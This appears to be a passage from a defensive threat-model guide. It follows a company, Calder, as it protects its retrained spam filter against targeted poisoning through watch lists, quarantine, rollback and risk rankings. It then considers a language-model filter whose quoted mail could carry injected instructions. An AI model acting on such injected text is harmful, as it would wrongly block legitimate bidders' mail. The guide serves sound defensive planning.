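Some mail should wait before it enters the training set. Calder holds back very long messages, mail from new senders that the filter labeled legitimate, and any spam that contains a name from the purchasing manager's watch list of invited bidders and their products. "Heron" normally appears in no spam, so an alarm set to go off at three spam messages containing the name would do so long before the 60th.

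Fraudsters who impersonate Heron will also set off the alarm. Calder wants to hear about them anyway, and their emails would raise the spam score of Heron's name even though nobody meant to poison the filter. A more careful attacker could leave out the name and use only the standard wording of a steel bid. The watch list would miss those emails, so Calder would depend on the Monday comparison.

Testing each message's effect on the filter, as Nelson and colleagues did, would not catch a focused attack either. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes these attacks as a persistent challenge.

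With weekly retraining, the filter learns from a new message within seven days. A one-week quarantine before training increases that delay to 7 to 14 days. Quarantining all training mail would give each new spam campaign another week before the filter adapted, so Calder quarantines only the risky groups.

### Rollback

Calder saves every weekly filter, together with its thresholds and a list of the messages it trained on. Restoring one takes a few minutes. The administrator has to stop the Sunday retraining first, or the following week's filter will be trained on the poisoned messages again. After restoring the old filter, Calder removes the attacker's messages from the training set and builds a clean filter.

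Calder next looks for the lost mail by rescoring everything in the spam folder with the clean filter and listing the messages that filter would have delivered. This works only if the messages still exist, so Calder keeps spam for 60 days. If the folder emptied itself after 30 days and Calder discovered the attack on day 33, the mail from the first three days would be gone, possibly including Heron's bid.

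Poisoned mail also stops affecting the filter once it leaves the four-week training window. With a one-year window, the attacker would have to send 780 spam messages instead of 60 for the same effect, but the damage could last a year. Calder keeps the short window because it trusts its weekly comparison to catch large changes. A company without such a comparison might prefer the longer window.

Bursztein advises companies to test their recovery process before they need it, including the controls that pause the system and the list of people to call. Calder practises its recovery process twice a year. The purchasing manager takes part because only the manager can extend a bidding deadline.

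### If likelihood counts for less

Microsoft's advice to rank by impact would change Calder's order. The middle column below is a compromise that uses the square root of likelihood.

| Attack | Impact × likelihood | Impact × √likelihood | Impact alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious mail let through | 20 | 8.9 | 4 |
| Mail pushed into the unsure band | 12 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Junk in the training data | 8 | 5.7 | 4 |
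| Legitimate mail blocked | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Poison aimed at one sender or topic | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Targeted poison ranks last, then fourth, then first, although the attack is the same each time. The ratings stand for ranges, so the products give only a rough order. Calder uses the first column to divide its staff's working week, most of which goes to phishing and the review queue. It uses the last column to decide which attacks need a written and rehearsed response.

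### If Calder buys its filter

A supplier's filter may learn from the mail of thousands of companies. If Heron's name appears in 3,000 legitimate messages across those companies, an attacker would need about 15,000 poisoned emails to match the effect of 60 at Calder. But if Heron writes only to Calder, 60 could still be enough in a filter that counts words as SpamBayes does. Some products also add a layer that learns from each customer's own reports, which would bring back the risk from the report button, so Calder has to ask the supplier whether its product does this.

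Evasion gets easier to prepare because anyone can buy the same product and test messages on their own account, where Calder will never see them. The specialists who reviewed Shapira and colleagues' method wanted it to include a question about the number of queries, because a large number can reveal an attacker, though it may not when the product is on open sale.

Calder also loses the ability to inspect the training data, and it may be unable to refuse an update or return to an old version. NSA advises customers to get formal certification that a supplier's data and models are free from data known to be compromised. That certification can't cover poison the supplier has missed. The contract should also require notice before each update, a way to delay it, and prompt warning of any compromise. Calder keeps its own test messages and runs them on every new version. It also keeps its rule about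 phone calls, which works with any filter.

### If the filter is a language model

Suppose Calder replaces SpamBayes with a language model that reads each email, looks up the five most similar past messages with their labels, and answers "spam", "legitimate" or "unsure". The managers would change several ratings:

| Attack | Own SpamBayes | Bought filter | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious mail let through | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
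| Mail pushed into the unsure band | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Junk in the training data | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Legitimate mail blocked | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Poison aimed at one sender or topic | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |

Bulk junk is less of a threat now that Calder no longer retrains the model every week, but targeted poison is more of one because stored examples take effect at once. For a first-time bidder, there may be no similar legitimate messages on file, so three targeted spam messages could make up most of the five examples the model is given. The watch list and the quarantine should therefore also cover the store of examples. Legitimate mail is also more likely to be blocked, because false alarms can vary by language and text in a quoted thread can now include an instruction to treat the thread as fraud.

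The data flow has a new stage, where a program combines the company's instructions, the past examples and the new email into one input. Microsoft treats this stage as its own security boundary and recommends clearly separating instructions from untrusted text. It also assumes that the model will sometimes confuse the two anyway, so the design has to limit the damage. Calder allows the model only to return one of the three labels, so the model can't send mail, open links or change its own instructions.

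In its release checks, Calder also runs each test message several times, because a language model may give different answers to the same message. It counts a correspondent as safe only if every run delivers the mail, and it repeats the tests when anyone edits the instructions.

### When to revise the threat model

Calder reviews the document every six months, but most revisions should follow a change in the system. A new source of training mail, a new button, different thresholds or a new destination for unsure mail can each make an entry wrong. A change that seems unrelated to security can do the same. For example, losing one of the two reviewers would cut the queue's capacity to 75 messages a day, when 100 arrive.

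An incident, a near miss or new evidence also calls for a revision. If MITRE's catalogue or a supplier reported a real case of targeted poisoning against a company's mail, Calder would raise the likelihood of that threat from 1 the same day. Embrace The Red similarly points out that a threat a team considered solved yesterday may not be solved today.

Bursztein observes that new attacks tend to appear when a company launches a product or when an attack suddenly becomes more profitable. Every large contract makes attacks on Calder more profitable. Before Calder invites bids worth more than $1 million, the purchasing manager updates the watch list, adds the mock bids to the test set and gives bidders a phone number to call if they don't receive a reply within a day.
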